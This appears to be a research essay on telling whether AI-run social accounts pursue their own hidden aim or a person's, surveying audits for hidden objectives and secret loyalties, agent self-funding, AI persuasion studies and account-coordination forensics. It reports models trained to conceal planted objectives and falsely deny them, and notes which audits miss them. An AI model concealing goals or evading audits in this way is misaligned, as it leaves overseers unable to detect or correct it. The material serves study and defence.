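For example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80 per cent of the time. The best constructed policy also moves toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average log probability it gives to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random has an MEG of 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese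 also has an MEG of 0.69, because its choices are just as far from random.

The score falls when a goal is easy to satisfy. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small simulated world, the score for reaching it went down because more policies would have succeeded. Similarly, if almost any political post on a site makes people angrier, the fact that an account's posts do so is little evidence that the account is trying to make people angrier.

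The score also depends heavily on which outcomes people measure. Any system that doesn't act randomly gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so we learn very little by scoring a language model against its own text. If nobody measures the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues also say that observation alone isn't enough to compute the score, because someone has to be able to run different policies in the same environment. Nobody can rerun two weeks of events in a country with different posts.

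### Why watching leaves several goals open

Suppose nine in ten posts from the water accounts are about contamination. The goal could be to get attention, to make people distrust the water companies, or to win an upcoming referendum on public ownership of water. If each of these goals predicts a water post with probability 0.9, the likelihood ratio between any two of them stays at 1, no matter how many posts are counted.

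Now suppose water stories stop getting attention. The chance that a post is about water might then be only one in ten if the goal is attention, but still nine in ten if the goal is distrust. If the next five posts are all about water, and we treat them as independent, they favour distrust over attention by 9 to the fifth power, or about 59,000 to 1. Distrust and the referendum remain equally well supported, perhaps until the vote is over, when an AI with the referendum goal would no longer have a reason to post.

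The same thing happened in one of Orseau and colleagues' runs, where the triangle changed direction partway. For a stretch, the calculation showed that the triangle wasn't heading for the magenta balloon, but not which of the other three it was heading for. In a related result, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate outcome as toward the distant one. If the water accounts can influence the referendum only by creating distrust, the evidence that distrust is their goal will be at least as strong as the evidence that winning the vote is, even if they create distrust only to win the vote.

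Sometimes an outage or a change in the site's rules provides a natural experiment. Otherwise, observers have to intervene themselves or look inside the system.

### What researchers have found inside models

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts from the problem that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to agents. The researchers had a language-model agent travel across a grid to a target and examined it with probes, which are small programs that learn to read information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map that included the positions of the agent and the target, and the agent's moves broadly fitted that map. This goes beyond predicting behaviour, because the model represented the target internally. But the researchers had chosen the target, so they knew what to look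 for, and an auditor usually doesn't.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic tested whether people could find a model's objective without being told what it was. The researchers first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It learned to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including things it had never been rewarded for, and further training taught it to conceal this objective.

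Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its training data and its weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. The fourth could only send it messages. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first three teams detected the objective and the fourth did not. The successful teams searched the training data, used unusual prompts that got around the model's concealment, and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into features that people can often label. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that simply asking the model about its objective had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions. Four teams are too few to show whether the weights or the data helped more.

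### Success rates in newer audits

People can't play such a game twice, because after the first round they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and gave it 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some would matter for public opinion, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, or scepticism about regulating AI whenever a specific law comes up. They also trained the models not to confess. The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any was right.

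| What the investigator could use in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 35.5% |
| Giving the model raw text to continue, with a second model writing many openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with similar help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with similar help | 51.6% |
| Reading summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
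| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools used the model's internals. Internal tools did help in some cases. On one version of the model that opposed AI regulation, sparse autoencoders raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, it was highest, at 51.3 per cent, on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It was lowest, at 22.2 per cent, on models that had learned it from example conversations, followed by stricter training against confessing.

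Every model in AuditBench had something planted in it, so these figures don't show how often the investigator would report finding something in a clean model. If the investigator reported a secret loyalty in half of the models that had one and a quarter of those that didn't, a report would only double the odds that a model had one.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tests for a suspected behaviour by briefly training the model on blatant examples of it, while allowing only a small random share of the model's adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick up the behaviour more easily. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they were built on.

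The method also detected a tendency that nobody is known to have planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that anyone can download, sometimes claims to have run code when it has no means of running any. With only 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers free to change, it learned this behaviour to 64 per cent of the level that full training produced. Under the same limit, it didn't learn at all to lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. An auditor can use the method without knowing what triggers a behaviour, but must already suspect the behaviour and have permission to train the model. Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Falsely claiming to have run code is a habit rather than a goal, because nothing suggests that the model would look for another way to mislead people about code if this one stopped working.

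Other researchers try to read a concealed goal directly from the model's internal activity. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about that activity in another model. In the tests reported in *Activation Oracles* (2025), it uncovered secrets better than other tools that examine a model's internals. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes its use on models that falsely denied their planted goals. Given a random false denial and a random honest answer, the oracle rates the false denial as more suspicious 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would be 50%. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) warns that current oracles make things up and give vague answers, and the changes it tested improved them only marginally.

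A denial may also be sincere. *Did you lie?* (2026) puts 22 yes-or-no questions to a version of the model from Anthropic's game, and cautions that such models may be unable to introspect. If so, a model could pursue an objective that it can't report, and a lie detector would miss it because the model wouldn't be lying.

The clearest evidence that part of a model drives an objective comes from changing that part. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: to promote an invented dessert brand, to defend an ancient theory of planetary motion, and to work in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They found internal features linked to each objective, and suppressing those features reduced the share of relevant answers that expressed the objectives from 100% to zero.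 The experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' test in that the researchers intervened and watched what changed.

All of this may be easier with planted goals than with goals that arise by accident. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give 61 small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. Tools that examine a model's internals could read the quirks much better in some models than in others, even when the models displayed them about equally often. Quirks blended into a model's normal training were often harder to read than those added afterwards. An accidental goal would probably be more like the blended kind, so success rates on planted goals may be too optimistic.

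### Why finding a goal doesn't rule out a person

Suppose investigators obtain the model behind the water accounts and find, by every method above, that it aims to make people distrust the water companies. Its operator knew nothing about this. Somebody else may still have put the goal there, even though the model looks like a concealed-goal system. Anthropic planted the objective that the model in its game hid from users, but an outsider who came across that model without knowing its history would also have found an AI with a hidden objective.

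Lamerton and Roger study the political version of this problem, secret loyalty, in which a model covertly advances the interests of a particular person or group while appearing to work normally. They planted loyalties to a politician and tested whether audits could detect them. Standard outside audits detected nothing when the auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, and rarely detected the loyalty even when they did. Checks of the training data could pick out planted examples.

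A model with a planted loyalty is part of a directed operation, even if it chooses every post itself and its operator is innocent, because whoever planted the loyalty chose the aim and expected the model to act on it. That person could be an employee of the developer or an outsider who got material into the model's training data. Finding a goal inside the model therefore counts against an undirected process, and against an agent that drifted from its task, but it doesn't show whether a person chose the goal.

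Investigators would have to find out how the goal got into the model. If it served one named politician, they would have reason to suspect that someone planted it, whereas ordinary training could easily produce a desire for high ratings. The content of the goal is only suggestive, because a model can absorb a political bias from ordinary text, and a careful saboteur could choose a goal that looks accidental. Better evidence would come from training the model again without the suspicious documents. If the goal disappeared, the documents probably caused it. Investigators would still need to know who wrote them and why, since a novelist and a foreign ministry could both write stories about an AI that undermines water companies. If the goal also appeared in several models trained on separate, carefully checked data, deliberate planting would become much less likely.

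### When investigators can't obtain the model

In the water case, investigators have posts, account records and perhaps some replies. Without the model, they can't read its internal activity, train it on test examples, search its training data, or run a copy with one instruction changed. If the writing style suggests a particular commercial model, they may be able to chat with that model, but the water accounts may be using a modified version or different instructions. The tools that did best in AuditBench didn't need the model's weights, but they did need freedom to prompt the model in unusual ways, and investigators can get only replies from an account on a social network.

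A platform can change how much posts about water earn and see how the accounts respond, which might show that something is working to keep distrust high. This test can't show whether the aim comes from the model's weights, from a file of notes on the agent's machine, or from a person who types new instructions every morning. Even if an audit of the underlying model found no such aim, it could still come from the notes or the person. If investigators seized the machine, they could check the notes and instructions within hours, but to find out how an aim got into the weights, they would also need the developer's training records.

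## Whether such a system could keep running and change what many people believe

An AI could have a hidden aim and still have no effect on a country. In the water case, the system could easily produce the posts, but it would also have to keep posting for weeks or months, and enough residents would have to believe what it posted, or at least believe that their neighbours did.

### What an agent needs to go on acting

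An agent needs computing power, money, accounts and a working model. People or companies normally supply all four.

| Need | Usual supplier | How the supply ends |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | A cloud company, or the owner's own machine | The company closes the server, or the owner switches off the machine |
| Money | The owner's bank card or an employer's budget | The card expires, or somebody questions the bill |
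| Accounts | The owner registers them, and platforms tolerate them | A platform suspends them or asks for proof of identity |
| A working model | A developer that sells access, or one that publishes a model for download | The developer closes the account or retires the model; a downloaded copy keeps working but needs more computing power from the owner |

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence from these suppliers. At the lowest level, a human sponsor provides the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and the agent stops if anyone ends its process or revokes its credentials. The agent that edited Wikipedia and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were all at this level.

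An agent could keep running without its owner noticing the bill. Qu and colleagues mention one system that reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, an agent that never paused would cost about $720 a month, which most hobbyists would notice. If the owner pays only for working time, an agent that wakes every half-hour and works for two minutes would cost about $48 a month. That is easy to overlook on a card statement, so the agent could run for months after its owner forgot about it.

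### Bots that ran for years

Simple programs have kept going for much longer than that. Wikipedia's editors have long used bots, scripts that do repetitive work such as correcting spelling, undoing vandalism and adding links. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes et al., 2016) examined every edit in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010 and counted how often one bot undid another's work. Over the ten years, the average bot on English Wikipedia undid other bots' edits 105 times, while the average human editor undid other humans' edits three times. Bots also made far more edits, and a smaller share of their edits undid anything.

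Some pairs of bots kept undoing each other's changes for years, typically with about a month between reversals. The share of pairs that did this didn't fall over the decade, which Tsvetkova and colleagues took to mean that owners hadn't become quicker at noticing. Most of the disputes, which no owner had intended, were about links between language editions, probably because the editions had slightly different naming rules. Tsvetkova and colleagues think these link disputes ended after 2013, when a shared database took over the links.

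*Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) repeats the analysis and disputes the picture of bots out of control. Its main example is Addbot, which undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia. Addbot's owner, Adam Shoreland, had applied to Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group in February 2013 for permission to remove the links those edits had added. Someone who sees only the edits can mistake this kind of supervised maintenance for the work of an unsupervised bot. Addbot ran after the decade that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied, so it doesn't refute their finding about slow owners.

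These bots show that a program needs very little intelligence to last. Their accounts lasted because Wikipedia's community had approved them and thought them useful. TomWikiAssist was far more capable but lacked that approval and didn't last. Many early agents on Moltbook also disappeared quickly.

### Agents with their own money

Some developers have tried to remove the human sponsor by giving an agent a cryptocurrency wallet, which it can use without a bank or proof of identity. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining the two technologies, argues that a wallet provides automation rather than autonomy. The agent can pay without waiting for anyone's approval, but an operator can still shut down the model or the servers.

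An agent reaches the second of Qu and colleagues' levels when it controls its own funds and can expect to earn at least what it spends:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, and C is the total cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, paying transaction fees and repeating failed attempts. Even an agent that meets this condition depends on a host, which can switch it off no matter how much money it has.

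Such a system would struggle to earn enough to keep running. Qu and colleagues cite a benchmark of freelance projects in which a leading agent completed only 2.5 per cent of jobs to an acceptable standard, or one in forty. If each attempt takes four hours at a dollar an hour, each success costs $160, and the agent breaks even only if a successful job pays at least that much. Newer models may well do better, and cheap attempts make a low success rate easier to afford. But dissatisfied clients would probably get the agent's account closed before it completed a job acceptably.

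Automaton is an open-source agent that its makers say can earn its own living. COAI Research's *Position*, which warns about such projects, quotes its tagline: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), reports Wen's claim that thousands of these agents are running. Wen, whose company is developing the technology, offers no independent verification there. The summary also says the agents use up $1,000 in server credits within minutes, which is evidence that somebody supplied the credits, but not that the agents earn enough to replace them.

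In *The paper got rejected here is what it cost*, a blog post written in the voice of an AI agent, samiopenlife makes the more modest claim of having spent $2,370 on 49 essays and one rejected paper. samiopenlife also concedes that "Someone else funds the API calls", meaning the fees for using the model. An outsider can't be sure that an agent wrote this, but the accounting is believable.

None of these cases shows an agent running without anyone paying for it or hosting it. Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility but find only limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing from November 2023, found that models were improving in controlled tests at some of what they would need to sustain themselves. But the institute considered them "currently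 unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Stronger models have appeared since then.

A system with a hidden aim might not need to support itself, though. If a company relies on an agent to answer its customers, the company pays the bills, renews the accounts and replaces the server when it fails. The agent only has to be useful enough for the company to keep it, and the main threat to a useful agent is that its owner replaces it with a better one. OpenAI's agents rebuilt the message board that the company had deleted, and OpenAI was paying for their computing the whole time.

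So investigators of the water accounts should expect to find someone paying, whichever explanation is true. They would learn more from finding out what that person thought the money was for.

### What a single conversation can do

In a typical experiment on AI persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, chat with a model instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. Researchers compare their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

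Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three such experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). A March 2025 version of GPT-4o, one of the most persuasive models, shifted people's views by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point, so an AI wouldn't need personal data on millions of residents to be persuasive.

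Models were most persuasive when instructed to provide plenty of facts and evidence, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Extra training for persuasion raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with a much larger commercial model. In the water case, a covert system that avoided commercial providers might therefore lose little persuasive power.

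In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could persuade voters. According to a summary on Fabio Giglietto's website, they ran four experiments around the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that in the presidential experiment, more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported Donald Trump or Kamala Harris.

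The chatbots raised support for their candidate by about 2 to 3 points out of 100, as Vargiu and Nai explain in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, told Scientific American that this was "not a huge effect", though substantially bigger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. The shifts in the British experiments were much larger, probably because people had hardly considered the policies involved but had known the presidential candidates for years. If so, persuading people of an obscure claim about water quality would be easier than changing their vote for president.

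### Against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at persuading. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, who weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

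| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the issues, each spent about eight hours on paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead, estimated separately for each experiment, from 6.0 points to 4.1.

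In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

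An AI that poses as a person on a social network would always face this limit, because nobody can type 294 words in a second. It would therefore lose much of its advantage by hiding what it is. But it would still be about as persuasive as a champion debater and, unlike a debater, could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The effects mostly faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed 2,782 people from the first three experiments, mostly about ten months after their conversations. Among the conversations they could follow up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision four and a half months later. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up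 in advance, but it is more useful here than the immediate results, because distrust would have to last until people voted to affect a referendum.

The participants in these experiments were also paid, whereas a campaign would have to get strangers to give it fourteen minutes of their attention. In the election experiments, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that it isn't clear whether the effects would appear in a real political setting.

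### Why real campaigns usually change little

Schroeder and colleagues report that one per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposure to content from Russia's 2016 Twitter operation, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. If a thousand users had viewed posts a thousand times in total, ten of them would have averaged 70 views each and the other 990 about 0.3 each. A campaign can therefore reach a large total while most people see little or none of it.

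Schroeder and colleagues don't regard the operation as a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread distrust and uncertainty. The result doesn't show what effect the same posts would have had if everyone had seen them. But more recent campaigns, including the Chinese one against Sanae Takaichi, also had trouble finding readers, even with AI helping to write their material.

Conventional campaigning isn't much more powerful. Hackenburg and colleagues cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's analysis of 59 randomised experiments on political advertising, which found small effects regardless of the message, sender or audience. They also point out that digital content varies much more in reach than in persuasiveness. A mediocre message with a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect than a brilliant one that reaches a few thousand people.

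Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, separate persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. A chatbot may be good at getting people to accept a message, but somebody has to pay to reach them. When the simulations included that expense, persuading a voter cost $48 to $74 with a language model, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The researchers conclude that chatbots probably don't yet pose a substantial persuasion threat to democracies, because exposure is hard to scale up, but they expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

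### Agreement without argument

A campaign can also influence people without persuading them in conversation, by giving them the impression that everyone else already agrees. Schroeder and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". They argue that people adjust their opinions more to what those around them seem to think than to evidence. A swarm of AI accounts could post the same claim in many separate communities, with each account writing in its own style and liking the others' posts. A resident who saw left-wing parents, right-wing anglers and a local gardening group all complaining about the water would reasonably find this more convincing than one long article.

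Being swayed by many reports is reasonable when they are independent, because independent reports do add up. Suppose a resident thinks the odds that the water is contaminated are 1 to 1,000, and that a neighbour is twice as likely to complain about the taste if it is. Each independent complaint then doubles the odds, so ten multiply them by 1,024 and make contamination about as likely as not, even if none of them contains an argument. If one program wrote all ten, together they deserve no more weight than a single complaint, and the odds should be at most 1 to 500. The resident's reasoning is correct in both cases, and the only mistake is believing that ten people wrote the posts.

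Faking a consensus may also take less effort than persuading people in conversation. Someone can read ten short comments in less than a minute without replying to any of them, and in a small forum ten comments may be most of what there is to read. The swarm doesn't need to type faster than a person, so posing as human hinders it less than it hinders a chatbot in a debate.

The claim that such a system could keep running and change what many people believe is mostly a forecast. Schroeder and colleagues describe their routes to harm as "conditional claims that may materialize". UBC Science's article about the paper, *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026), says that full-scale swarms "remain theoretical" and quotes the last author, Jonas Kunst, as saying "We're not predicting outcomes". *The New Influence War*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, summarises the same paper but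 says that the threat "is already here", citing AI-generated propaganda and fake news outlets in recent elections in Taiwan and India. Those examples are real, but a fake news site isn't a swarm of lasting personas that coordinate and adapt, and its existence doesn't show that it changed anyone's mind.

In the USC simulation, AI accounts boosted one another's posts and gained re-shares, but the audience also consisted of AI agents. Researchers could run a better test by recruiting real people to a mock discussion site, varying how many of the other accounts are secretly run by one program, and asking the participants about the topic again a month later. They could tell everyone the truth afterwards. If opinions changed more with ten fake accounts than with one, and the difference lasted, the forecast would have some direct support.

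People may also adapt. Kevin Leyton-Brown, who co-wrote the paper, told UBC Science that swarms would likely make people trust unknown voices on social media less. If residents assumed that most strangers online were fake, each complaint would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and even a thousand would hardly change their beliefs. That would defeat the false consensus, but residents would also ignore their real neighbours' warnings if the water ever was contaminated.

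### How many people would change their minds

A rough calculation illustrates the difficulty of changing what many people believe. Suppose an AI draws 1 per cent of a country's 10 million adults into a conversation, 5 per cent of those 100,000 people change their view, and half of the changes last. The AI would have lastingly changed the views of 2,500 people, or 0.025 per cent of the country's adults.

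10,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2,500

That is 0.025 per cent of the adults, or one person in 4,000.

The 5 per cent figure is invented but plausible. According to Briefly's *Chatbots Are Surprisingly Effective at Swaying Voters*, an extract from press coverage of the election experiments, one in 35 people who had said they would not vote for Trump changed their minds after talking with the pro-Trump bot. The figure was one in 21 for the pro-Harris bot and about one in ten in Canada and Poland. Assuming that half the changes last is generous. The average effect fell to roughly a third of its original size after a month in the election experiments, and to about 14 per cent after ten months in the 2026 follow-up. The average effect doesn't count how many people changed their minds, but if that number fell at the same rate, about 700 of the 5,000 changes would remain after ten months.

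| What changes in the calculation | People whose view changes for good | Share of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,500 | 0.025% |
| Only 14% of changes last | 700 | 0.007% |
| Every change lasts | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 10% are persuaded instead of 5% | 5,000 | 0.05% |
| 48% are persuaded | 24,000 | 0.24% |
| 40% of adults have a conversation | 100,000 | 1% |
| Every adult has a conversation | 250,000 | 2.5% |

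The 48 per cent, from experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, is the share of people who had opposed a policy before talking to the AI and supported it afterwards. This is close to the best case for a chatbot with a paid and attentive audience. Even at that rate, an AI that reached 1 per cent of the country would change the minds of only about one adult in 400. Making the changes permanent could at most double the effect. Reach could grow a hundredfold, and it would have to grow most for many people's beliefs to change.

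A small number of voters can still decide a close vote. If 2,500 people switch from one side of a referendum to the other, the gap between the sides changes by 5,000. But an AI would need to know in advance that the vote would be that close, and most public questions aren't decided by such a small margin.

The calculation also leaves out some things that could make the effect larger. People who change their minds may persuade their friends, and an AI could talk to the same person every week. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it. If weekly conversations prevented fading, the factor for lasting change would stay close to 1, but the AI would have to hold people's attention for months.

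The AI would need money to reach people as well as to keep running. If half of the changes in view fade, it would initially have to persuade 200,000 people for 1 per cent of adults to change their view permanently. At Chen and colleagues' prices, this would cost between $9.6 million and $14.8 million. An agent that barely earns enough to pay for its server couldn't afford that. A ministry or a wealthy donor could, but if one of them paid, the water campaign would most likely be a directed operation.

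A system that people already use wouldn't have to pay to reach an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and feeds and search engines reach even more. Suppose 4 million of the 10 million adults use one assistant, and a slight slant in its answers changes the minds of only 0.5 per cent of them, a tenth of the rate assumed above. If half of those changes last, 10,000 people end up with a different view, four times as many as in the original calculation. The developer would pay for the computing, and the users would start the conversations.

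A campaign might also reach many people through chatbots it does not control. Schroeder and colleagues describe pro-Kremlin sites that publish the same articles on hundreds of domains and have few human visitors. They infer that the sites are mainly intended for programs that collect text for training language models. If a popular chatbot then repeated the sites' claims, millions of people could read them. The aim in this case would come from the people who ran the sites, not from the chatbot.

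A popular assistant with a hidden aim would therefore have a reliable sponsor and a large audience. It would also be much easier to examine than a network of anonymous accounts, because anyone could ask it about the water companies a thousand times, compare its answers with a rival's, and publish the difference. The slant would stay hidden only if it were too small to show up in such comparisons or appeared only with certain users, and either would reduce the number of people it could influence.

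## Traces that separate unattended software from people at work

Anyone can question a chatbot suspected of a slant, but anonymous accounts can ignore investigators or lie to them. Investigators of the water accounts would therefore start with when the accounts posted, what links they shared, how they worded their posts, and which addresses they connected from.

### How investigators link accounts

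Investigators usually compare accounts in pairs. They choose a kind of trace, count how often two accounts share it, and compare that count with what they would expect from unrelated accounts. They then link the pairs that share the trace more often than expected and look for clusters. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco et al., 2021) describes a general version of this method.

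Suppose two accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. The chance that a given post by one falls within 12 seconds of a post by the other is about 10 × 24 / 86,400, or 0.28 per cent. We would expect about three such coincidences in a thousand posts. Three hundred would need an explanation, though it could be harmless, such as a news alert both accounts follow or a scheduling tool that publishes on the hour.

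Shared links are stronger evidence of coordination when they are rare. Thousands of unrelated people post the same story from a national broadcaster, but few would post the same five pages from a site with almost no readers. For text, investigators can count the words or phrases two posts share. This works well for detecting copied slogans but less well for detecting a language model, which can write the same complaint in many ways.

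Shared infrastructure includes login addresses, devices, payment cards and registration patterns. Platforms can see most of this, while outsiders often have only account names and posts. Accounts with similar names may not have the same owner. Ning Li, a researcher at Tsinghua University, found that 31 per cent of an early sample of agents on Moltbook, the discussion site for AI agents, belonged to groups with the same base name. One group of 167 agents used the name "coalition_node", which looks like the work of one owner, but another 125 used "Gpt", which many people could have chosen independently.

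Shared timing, wording and links can show that accounts are coordinated, but not who chose their aim. If a residents' association asked its members to post the same complaint about the water at eight on Monday evening, their posts would share all three. So would posts by a ministry's staff, a forgotten program or an AI with a concealed goal.

On Moltbook, even accounts with different owners could look coordinated. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents regularly downloaded an instruction file from the site's server and followed it. After the site redesigned this file in March, the number of posts per day halved. Thousands of accounts had changed their behaviour together without any agreement among their owners.

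### Measuring a heartbeat

In the week after Moltbook opened in late January 2026, its agents seemed to be claiming consciousness, founding a religion and declaring humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to establish how much of this came from agents acting alone, using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days.

Li's method relies on the heartbeat, the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent. Moltbook's instructions told agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours. An agent that nobody was prompting should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post whenever an idea occurs to them should make the intervals uneven. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

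CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / mean gap

Suppose one agent's gaps between posts are 4.0, 4.2, 3.9, 4.1 and 3.8 hours. The mean is 4.0 hours and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.04. Another agent has gaps of 0.2, 9, 1, 0.5 and 9.3 hours. Its mean is also 4.0 hours, but its standard deviation is about 4.2, so its coefficient is about 1.05. Dividing by the mean lets us compare an agent that posts every hour with one that posts every day.

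Li counted only posts, because an agent can reply to a mention at any time. Li also ignored gaps of less than a second, treating them as duplicate submissions, and classified only authors with at least five posts.

| Coefficient of variation | Authors | Share of those classified | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% | Autonomous |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% | Autonomous |
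| 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% | Unclear |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% | Human-influenced |
| Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% | Human-influenced |

The study's main result is that 15.3 per cent of active agents were autonomous and 54.8 per cent were human-influenced. Only 9,838 agents had posted the five or more times needed to count as active, so these groups make up about 2.7 and 9.6 per cent of all agents in the data. The other 82 per cent posted too rarely to be classified by timing.

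### What else makes timing regular or irregular

People can post on a schedule too, as the owner of the Bangladeshi news factory did, and a ministry clerk could use the same kind of tool. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook every twenty minutes, wrote the seven steps every agent followed in each session, and restarted sessions by hand when something failed. An outsider who saw only the regular schedule could easily conclude that nobody was directing these agents. Li acknowledges that a sophisticated operator could imitate a heartbeat, but expects the operator to lose flexibility by doing so.

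An agent that nobody is prompting can also post irregularly. The examples below are hypothetical, and the software does everything in each of them.

| What the unattended agent does | Coefficient | Li's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every four-hourly check | 0 | Autonomous |
| Checks every four hours and posts at half of the checks, at random | 0.71 | Unclear |
| Posts five times, a minute apart, at every four-hourly check | 1.96 | Human-influenced |
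| Posts every four hours for two days, is cut off for 44 hours, then continues for two days | 1.40 | Human-influenced |

In the second example, the coefficient is the square root of 1 − q, where q is the chance of posting at each check. An agent therefore has to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5. But Moltbook's agents were supposed to decide at each check whether they had anything to post, so a selective agent would score as less autonomous than one that posted every time.

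Bursts like those in the third example are common. *Form Without Function* covers 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over forty days. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated the coefficient for the 100 most active agents that were still running near the end. It was well above 0.7 for 99 of them, yet they were plainly automated. One performed 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. These agents typically acted in rapid bursts separated by pauses.

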